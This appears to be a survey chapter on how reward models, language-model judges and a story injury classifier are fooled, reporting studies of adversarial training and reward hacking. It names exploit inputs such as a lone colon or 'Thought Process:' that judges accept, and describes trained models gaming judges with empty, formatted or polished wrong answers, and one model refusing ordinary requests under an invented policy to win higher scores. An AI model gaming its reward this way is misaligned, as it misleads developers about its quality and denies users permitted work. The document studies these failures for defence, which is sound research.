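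Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced the human labels with an automatic search for mistakes. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The search maximises $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, as long as $R_1$ stays above the average for ordinary answers. Here $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $\lambda$ is now a weight of 8 to 12. Such strong disagreement suggests that one of the reward models is badly wrong, and the large weight on $R_2$ makes it likely that the answer is bad.

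The search found failures in three leading reward models. An attack counted as a success if the reward model scored the new answer above an ordinary answer that people judged better.

| Reward model | Success rate, judged by people | A kind of answer that scored well |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | The prompt repeated |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | Long text with gibberish in the middle |
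| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | Text without punctuation |

Attacks on one reward model seldom worked on another. Llama 405B, a language model used as a judge, confirmed the attack's success in only 24% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the same answers sometimes fool such judges too.

The repair added about 1,000 new pairs to a reward model's training data, each with an ordinary answer as the preferred one and an attack as the rejected one. The reward model was then retrained from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. Their best performance rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality took longer to decline.

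The experiments also help explain why penalising disagreement during training has limited value. Small disagreements are mostly noise, and only large ones are a good sign of a bad answer. The combined score $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ had almost no correlation with quality as judged by a gold model for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for answers from the attack.

The method took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks are too similar. The search also misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly, so shared errors remain a problem here too. Another method, which adds pairs using answers to unrelated prompts, takes less compute and was a strong competitor, although training was less stable with it.

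The two-round result is encouraging compared with Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where 15 rounds of retraining failed to protect a digit classifier. But it applies to only one attack, which started its search from a model that writes ordinary sentences. Zhang and colleagues' search wasn't limited to readable text and needed no second reward model. They suggest adding the gibberish they found to reward models' training data, but haven't tested whether a new search would then find different gibberish.

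## Language-model judges that accept empty answers

Developers can also use an ordinary language model as a judge. They give it a question, one or two answers and grading instructions, and it outputs a verdict, such as "yes", a mark out of ten, or the name of the better answer. Language-model judges are convenient because almost any capable model can do this without further training.

### From a verdict to a rank or a reward

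If a question has a known correct answer, the judge's prompt can include it as a reference, so the judge only has to decide whether the submitted answer matches it. A simple program can do this too, but it may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such grading errors. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 answers that automatic rules had rejected were correct. Language-model judges tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule accepted no wrong answers, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of them.

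Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out the answer itself or go by how convincing the given answer looks. Developers use this kind of judging for essays, advice and other tasks with no single right answer, and for training on questions whose answers nobody has written down.

A leaderboard combines many verdicts into a rank. In AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, a GPT-4 judge compares the tested model's answer to each of 805 instructions with a fixed competitor's answer, and the leaderboard ranks models by win rate, adjusted for answer length. Training instead turns each verdict into a reward, usually 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to each question, often eight, and training reinforces the ones whose reward is above the group's average.

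In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that early leaderboards were easy to cheat. They entered a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to all 805 instructions, and its adjusted win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. The reply caused GPT-4, the judge, to misidentify which parts of its prompt were the answers to compare. Replies that praised themselves, the most obvious way to cheat, won less than 1% of the time.

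### A training run that collapsed to two words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler failure by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge had a reference answer for every question. During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openings with no solution after them. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct. A small KL penalty during training didn't prevent the collapse.

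They then tested a range of judges on ten inputs of this kind: a blank space, single punctuation marks, and short phrases in several languages that introduce a solution. They paired each input with questions and reference answers from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning. None of the inputs answers any question, so every "yes" from a judge is a false positive.

The table shows results for eight judges. "Worst" is the highest rate for any one input on any one benchmark. Accuracy is measured on VerifyBench, a separate set of ordinary answers with human labels. The last two judges were specially trained as graders.

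| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

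A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how often it accepts empty ones. Llama-3-70B was only about three points less accurate than o1, but it accepted 13 times as many empty answers. People rarely submit an empty answer, such as a lone colon, so a test built from ordinary answers can't show how a judge handles them.

Blocking a list of known phrases wouldn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million sentences and words for close matches in meaning to their English phrases, and tried a few of the closest. GPT-4o accepted one of them as a correct answer to half of the problems in a grade-school arithmetic set.

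### Judges that answer the question themselves

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question on their own. Suppose the reference answer is 12 and the submitted answer is a colon. A judge that works out 12 may compare its own answer with the reference and reply "yes" without considering the colon. The researchers noticed Claude 4 sometimes doing this.

The idea could also explain an odd pattern in the Qwen2.5 family. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but it was a poor judge in general, agreeing with GPT-4o only slightly more often than chance. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with fairly few false positives. False positives rose again in the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, which are better at solving the questions.

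Zhao and colleagues tested the idea by removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. The share of empty answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. But it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the general reasoning benchmarks, so there must be another cause.

If judges accept empty answers because they have solved the question, they should do so most often on easy questions. This is true of o1, which accepted 17.6% of empty answers on grade-school arithmetic and 0.4% on competition problems. Claude 4 did the opposite, accepting 4.7% on the arithmetic and 28.2% on the competition problems. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence a partial validation and leave the mechanism to future work.

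Asking judges to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Truncated answers as negative examples

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They took 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically states what the solution will find without working toward it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences wrong, added them to the original set, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result. None of the ten test inputs appeared in the added data.

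This judge, listed in the table as Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of empty answers. It didn't become too strict, since it agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a grader. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model but trained only on the original 160,000 answers, accepted 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B without this training. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining false acceptances.

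Rejecting a fixed list of inputs is also easier than withstanding a search for new ones, and Zhao and colleagues didn't train a new model against the repaired judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that did. With an ordinary judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on one mathematics dataset, mostly to empty outputs. The researchers then trained the judge to reject the inputs that had fooled it, which prevented all eight such collapses across two datasets. Yet a fresh search found other inputs that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Similarly, new images could still fool Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifier after every round of retraining.

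### Why training finds some flaws and misses others

A judge's flaw affects training only if the model sometimes writes the input that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure,

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers the model writes per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of them that fit a given pattern, and FPR is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. If a model writes 256 answers per step, 1% of them are a lone punctuation mark and the judge accepts 80% of those, the pattern earns about two rewards per step.

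Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. At first, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers fitted any of the 14 patterns under study, and none of the patterns took hold within 300 steps. They therefore first trained the model on examples that contained the patterns in known proportions. Across 36 runs with seven judges, the model exploited a pattern in 12. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the one the judge accepted most readily.

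Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and GRPO's comparison within groups helps explain why. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a fraction $q$, training gives each accepted answer a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The weight is 2.47 if the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, but 0.54 if it accepts six. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to receive a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, several correct answers are rewarded too, so training reinforces the empty one less.

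These experiments used one small model and planted patterns, so they don't show how often exploitation happens in normal training. They suggest that many training runs can use a badly flawed judge before a model learns to exploit the flaw.

### Wrong answers that look right

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a similar case. Su compared 16 combinations of models and training data, and 15 behaved normally. In the other, Qwen3-4B was trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o judging its answers against the reference answers. Around step 400, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a factual test not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%, as scored by the same judge.

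Su then searched 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training for the reference answer or its main words. Only 6.7% of the answers contained either. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the 150 answers, and 85% of those it accepted didn't contain the reference or its main words. The post doesn't explain why this acceptance rate is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and invented "key context" sections. GPT-4o graded 95% to 97% of the answers the same way five times in a row, so its verdicts weren't random.

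To isolate the effect of formatting, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure the answers of models that hadn't learned the trick, without changing their content. The share that the judge accepted rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, or by 12 to 17 points when a newer model did the restructuring. Su attributes this to formatting, but the rewriting models may have corrected some answers, which could explain why the newer one produced larger gains.

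Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and hasn't seen the problem since. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the problem was already rare. If the new prompt made no difference and each run still had a 1 in 16 chance of going wrong, there would be a 28% chance of seeing no problems in 20 runs.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied judges that have no reference answers. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics questions and judged its own answers, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. A program separately checked whether each final answer exactly matched the correct one. This check was independent because neither the judge nor the training process had access to its results.

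Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. By the end, at least 78% of the accepted answers were wrong. These were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes, not empty answers. When Zhou used the same data and algorithm but rewarded exact matches instead, the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly. The inflated acceptance rate therefore came from optimising for the judge's approval.

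Accuracy was low because Zhou had made the model answer without reasoning first, to leave plenty of room for errors. The amount of room matters. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \leq 1-a.$$

The model's accuracy was about 0.2, so the judge could overstate it by at most 0.8, and the measured gap was 0.74. When the model could reason, its accuracy before training was 0.84, so the gap could be at most 0.16, and it was 0.09. Lyu and colleagues' model also exploited its judges only on problems it usually got wrong.

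The effect doesn't always occur, even when it is possible. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs, but accuracy did not. The other two runs showed no inflation.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons at length before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests, such as writing an essay, where exact matching is impossible. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and had it label the training data for smaller judges, much as a large model did in Gao and colleagues' reward model experiments. Some of the smaller judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Liu and colleagues then trained language models using each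 smaller judge's scores as the reward, and had the gold judge score the results.

The judges that scored immediately gave higher and higher scores, mostly reaching the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. Giving a judge a detailed marking scheme that the gold judge had written for each request improved agreement between the two but didn't stop the hacking.

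With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, and for the model based on Llama-3.1-8B they rose especially fast late in training. Liu and colleagues read this model's answers and found that it was refusing ordinary requests. It cited a made-up policy forbidding the request, then added a passage assessing its refusal as correct. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected did this. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

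The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a leaderboard on which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the section with harder prompts, but a second Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% there.

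The gold judge was a poor independent check because the reasoning judges had learned by imitating examples of its reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without those examples led to ordinary reward hacking, which the gold judge detected by giving lower scores. Imitation therefore seems to have made the small reasoning judges similar enough to the gold judge that a search for answers they scored highly also found the gold judge's weaknesses. The reasoning judges would have looked like a success if Liu and colleagues hadn't read the answers.

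### Comparing the remedies

**Reference answers** narrow the judge's task, but a judge that has one can still accept an empty answer. The judges in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run and in Su's anomalous run both had reference answers. For mathematics, a reference is much more useful when the question is left out of the judge's prompt. Leaving it out is harder for open-ended questions, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

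**Panels** of judges can still accept most wrong answers. After Zhou's training, a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge separately accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. A panel that required all three to agree still accepted 55%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%, so most of the failure came from the judges' high individual acceptance rates. The panel did worse in two other runs, and its average over all three was 65%.

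Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that got past all three judges from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

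**Solving the question first** made the judge accept far fewer wrong answers in Zhou's experiments. It accepted 71.9% of them when the prompt told it to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou also trained a model with a judge that solved each question without seeing the submitted answer and accepted only matching answers. This judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers in the audits, but the model's accuracy still didn't improve.

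This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that judges accept empty answers because they solve the question themselves. But on their account, the judge compares its own answer with the reference and ignores the submission. Zhou's judge has no reference, so it has to compare its own answer with the submission, and a submission containing only a colon would fail.

The method requires a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the arithmetic questions. On programming tasks, solving the problem first made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Zhou's method also relies on answers that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't extend to essays.

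**Hidden exact-match checks** have the same limit, but they don't depend on any model's judgment. They exposed the problem in Zhou's study, and a cruder search for the reference answer exposed it in Su's. These checks take little effort because developers need correct answers for only a sample of questions. But they can only show developers that something has gone wrong. If developers put a check into the reward, it is no longer independent, and using it occasionally may not be enough. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, replacing the flawed checker with a trusted one every ten steps only slowed the damage in the milder cases. Preventing a complete collapse took a trusted check every second step.

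*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a language-model judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to a set of reference ratings, which were based partly on scores by human experts. The optimiser replaced the whole marking scheme with a placeholder. The judge then gave no ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 everywhere. These defaults happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's earlier ratings were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

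Wahi's later system lets a language-model judge advise on each change, but fixed rules can overrule its approval. The system also plants test cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Wahi acknowledges that the judge's weaknesses remain, because fixed rules can't check whether an instruction makes sense.

Targeted negative examples are the easiest way to fix a known weakness, and Zhao and colleagues' results show that they can generalise to similar inputs. They give less protection against a new search for inputs that fool the judge, or against the polished wrong answers that Su and Zhou found. Those answers had a lot of content, whereas a judge trained on truncated sentences learns to reject answers that have none.

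### Judges in late 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on ordinary answers. The substantial preference for longer answers found in earlier studies had almost disappeared. Some judges still favored answers based on whether they came first or second, while others no longer did. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the two positions almost equally often, while GPT-5.4 chose one position about 58% of the time and the small Qwen 3 8B about 69%.

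Norman and colleagues also argue that published agreement rates make judges look better than they are, because two graders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two graders give the same verdict on a share $p_o$ of the cases, and would do so on a share $p_e$ by luck alone, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

On MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. This gap probably arises partly because the agreement rate leaves out cases that the experts called a tie.

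Judges also remain sensitive to prompt wording. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a longer prompt lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3% but barely changed Claude Sonnet 5's, which went from 96.8% to 97.2%.

Judges now differ widely in how often they accept empty answers, even when they come from the same developer. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen judges released in 2026 on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single punctuation mark as the correct answer to 84.7% of the problems but rejected almost every other test input. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no test input on more than 1.5% of the problems. The most reliable judge in the study was xVerify, a much smaller model built specifically to check answers. It accepted no test input on more than 0.4% of the problems, and no model learned to exploit it during training.

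All the judges in that study have open weights, and Norman and colleagues tested leading commercial models only on ordinary answers, so neither study shows whether the newest commercial judges still accept empty answers.

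## Training a classifier on the mistakes people find: the injury classifier

In 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, set out to build a program that continues stories and almost never describes anyone getting hurt. The team used injuries in fan fiction as a harmless stand-in for mistakes by future AI systems that could be disastrous even once. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as avoiding even one catastrophic failure in use while still doing the ordinary task well. The team paid people to find the injury classifier's mistakes, trained the classifier on those mistakes, and repeated the process.

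### A story generator with a filter

The system had two parts. The generator, a language model trained further on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, read all four and estimated the probability that the last one introduced an injury or made a known injury worse. If that probability was above a threshold, the program discarded the sentence and had the generator write another, up to 100 times.

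People had to agree on what counted as an injury before they could label any examples. The rules were eight pages long, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* They classed harm to a vampire as an injury, but not harm to a skeleton.

The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, about 10% of which contained an injury. Three rounds of attack followed:

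1. Contractors typed stories into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a story if they believed it contained an injury and it scored below 5%. They wrote 1,492.
2. GPT-3 reworded these stories, and the team kept 12,514 versions that the classifier also failed to reject.
3. Contractors edited existing stories with the help of software, which produced 4,904 more. The software highlighted the words that most affected the score. It also suggested replacements for any word, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

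After each round, people labelled the new stories, and the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed an equal number of the original excerpts each time, so that a later classifier couldn't do better just by having more data.

Astral Codex Ten describes trying the software on a story about a nuclear bomb. Calling the explosion a flower of light lowered the score to 37.91%. Accepting the suggested replacements, which included naming one of the planes "the Chrysalis", lowered it to 0.75%.

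### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this kind of training as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. The set $S$ contains the changes an attacker may make, such as altering each pixel by a small amount. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low under that attack. ACET has the same structure but starts from noise.

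If the loss is close to zero for every allowed change, no attack within $S$ can succeed on those images. Mądry and colleagues didn't get the loss that low, but their best networks still classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

For the story filter, an attacker may use any text. If $I$ is the set of all possible excerpts that contain an injury, the problem becomes something like

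$$\min_\theta\ \max_{x \in I} L(\theta,\, x,\, \text{injury}),$$

together with the usual loss on harmless excerpts, without which the classifier could simply reject everything.

Attacking a text classifier is much harder than attacking an image classifier. A cat photograph with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat, so the correct label is known in advance. But changing one word of a story can add or remove an injury, so a person has to check each attack. Labellers found injuries in only 62% of the software-assisted rewrites. An attacker can also adjust pixels gradually along the gradient, but can only change text by swapping whole words.

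We also can't easily tell whether an attack on text has come close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses, which suggests that gradient searches would not find much higher ones. No comparable check exists for contractors inventing stories. Training on the failures they find lowers the loss on those failures, but the worst-case loss may be much higher.

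The team let contractors write sentences that the generator would probably never produce, which made attacks easier to collect. This also suited the long-term aim, because a future AI system might try to get past its filters.

### What the training changed

The table compares the first classifier with the one trained on all three rounds of attacks. Story quality is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one, so 50% means filtering did not reduce quality.

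| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest injury score accepted | 0.174% | 0.18% |
| Story quality | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Harmless excerpts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Minutes to find a failure with the software | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure without it | 20 | 44 |

The very strict threshold reduced quality only slightly because a story can continue in many ways. The filter rejected only about a quarter of ordinary sentences, and comparisons where the unfiltered sentence would also have passed counted as ties. The loss therefore came from the rejected quarter, where people still preferred the replacement roughly 48% of the time. Some prompts had much worse results. In Astral Codex Ten's nuclear bomb example, the only displayed continuation that passed was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time.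 Ziegler and colleagues caution that such a strict threshold may not be workable for other tasks.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. About 2.4% of unfiltered continuations contained an injury. The team estimated that the rate fell to about 0.003% with the first classifier and 0.002% with the last, with wide margins of error. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the first classifier and its strict threshold.

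An average over ordinary stories can hide much higher risks on particular prompts, because drawing new sentences until one passes is itself a mild search. Suppose the classifier accepts 0.1% of injurious sentences and 75% of harmless ones. If 2.4% of the generator's sentences are injurious, about 3 in 100,000 accepted sentences will be too. But if a fight scene makes 99% of them injurious, the share among accepted sentences is

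$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.75} \approx 12\%.$$

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to deliberately fool the classifier. The final classifier also caught most of the stories written to fool earlier versions. Stories written to fool the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so training had mostly missed old weaknesses rather than introduced new ones. But a contractor could still fool the final classifier in under half an hour.

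### How many samples a rare failure needs

If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of random inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, $n$ must be large enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956.$$

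Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 samples with no failures. The number of samples required is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure turns up, the claim of one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 samples instead.

Redwood's test set of 100,033 excerpts was large enough to support claims of about this size, but much too small to compare the classifiers. Distinguishing a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 from one of 2.2 in 100,000 would take several million labelled samples for each classifier.

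Researchers have since tried to estimate rare failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how to break a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one output in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, then one in a million reaches the sixth, and each step needs only a modest sample. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a language model's internal state to direct more of the sampling to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

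*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead measures how likely each test question is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of questions increases. Its forecasts for 90,000 questions, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases.

Like test accuracy, these estimates depend on how the inputs are drawn, so they don't apply to inputs that somebody has searched for. Searching can make failures much easier to find. For Redwood, finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would have meant labelling about 30,000 continuations, for around $10,000, while a contractor with the software could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8.

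### The team's later assessment

In September 2022 the team published a more critical assessment, which said that its first announcement had been too positive. The project had fallen well short of its aim. Random sampling still turned up failures, and the classifier could still miss obvious injuries. In one example, which took about 40 minutes to find, it gave an injury score of 0.10% to a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". Astral Codex Ten suggests that such examples work by placing a brief moment of violence between a gentle romance and an abrupt change of genre.

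The classifier had also learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary 50% threshold, it labelled as harmless more than 99% of the software-assisted rewrites held back for validation, although about two-thirds of them contained an injury. The team thought the model was too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 human-written attacks.

The instructions to contractors were part of the problem. The team had asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the story, so they wrote borderline cases. A typical one only hinted that somebody had been killed the day before. The team needed obvious injuries that the classifier missed, and low scores were a poor proxy for those.

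Contractors also reused tricks that worked, and the team didn't retrain the classifier often enough to make them look for new ones. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. The retrained AlexNet had similarly learned to recognise the style of CPPN images.

The classifier made some mistakes because it didn't understand the story. In one story, a crate will crush Jackie's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out, and in the next sentence the timer runs out. A larger model might understand this, but researchers would learn little about adversarial training from that improvement.

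The team thought better choices might have produced a better classifier, so they didn't take the project as proof that the approach can't work. They suggested retraining after many small batches of attacks, rewarding contractors for examples with obvious injuries, and choosing a task in which accidental failures are less likely. They also proposed letting an attacker describe a kind of situation in which the model would fail, without writing an example. A model might, for instance, misbehave only when its input includes a Bitcoin transaction record long enough to show that the year is 2030. An attacker could know this but be unable to produce such a record.

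### Testing a defence with a search designed against it

Research on image classifiers had already shown that a defence can easily look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write that later tests showed most newly proposed defences without mathematical guarantees were flawed. Many of those tests used standard attacks already available when the defences came out.

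A defence can withstand an existing attack just by making the attack's search fail, for example by hiding the gradient that the search follows. Inputs that fool the classifier still exist, and a search adapted to the defence can find them. A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs the search accordingly.

Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives an example from a paper at a leading security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images. When Carlini ran the paper's own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested, even though the attack was meant to cause errors. After he corrected the direction of the search, accuracy fell to 5%.

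Simple checks can catch many faulty tests of a defence. Schwinn and colleagues point out that an attack with more computing time should do at least as well as one with less. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, since they can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If either check fails, the problem is probably in the attack, and the good result is weak evidence that the defence works.

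These checks are harder to apply to language models because there is no natural limit on how much of a text an attacker may change, and people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. As of early 2025, automatic attacks were also weaker than attacks by skilled people, so a failed automatic attack was poor evidence of safety. Carlini thinks text may be easier to defend than images because it offers fewer possible inputs, but he expects it to be harder to tell whether a defence works for text.

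Redwood ran new attacks against its final classifier, which is much better than retesting it on old examples. But the contractors used the same software that had produced much of the training data, so the doubling in the time they took to find a failure measures resistance to a familiar kind of attack. When the researchers tried other strategies with the software, they found more obvious injuries than the contractors had.

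### Does the protection carry over to new attacks?

Researchers have used the same approach to repair reward models and, with truncated answers, language-model judges. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. Most of its attacks on reward models used a search to edit a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one. Another added an unrelated sentence to a good answer and succeeded if the score rose at all.

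The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The last row combines the three kinds of training above it with training on small changes to the model's internal representation of words.

| Trained against | Typos and word shuffling | Gradient-guided word swaps | Plausible word swaps | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and word shuffling | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
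| Gradient-guided word swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Added sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All of these | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack gave some protection against others, but each kind of training worked best against its own attack. None of the models trained on plausible word swaps, and that attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time. The combined training raised the average number of search steps it needed from 49 to 83, much as Redwood's training made its contractors slower. The success rates are high partly because the search could run for 512 steps and try 256 candidates at each one. The combined training barely changed accuracy on ordinary answers, which fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

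Training against one attack can make another more effective. Training a search-ranking model against attacks that add sentences cut their success rate from 21.1% to 0.2%, but raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%.

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026), a small study using synthetic texts, found a similar pattern in a classifier that picks one option from a list. Training on known attacks cut the success rate of new kinds of misleading sentences from 33% to 3%. It cut the success rate of new ways of altering individual characters only from 25% to 20%, even though the training had included some altered characters.

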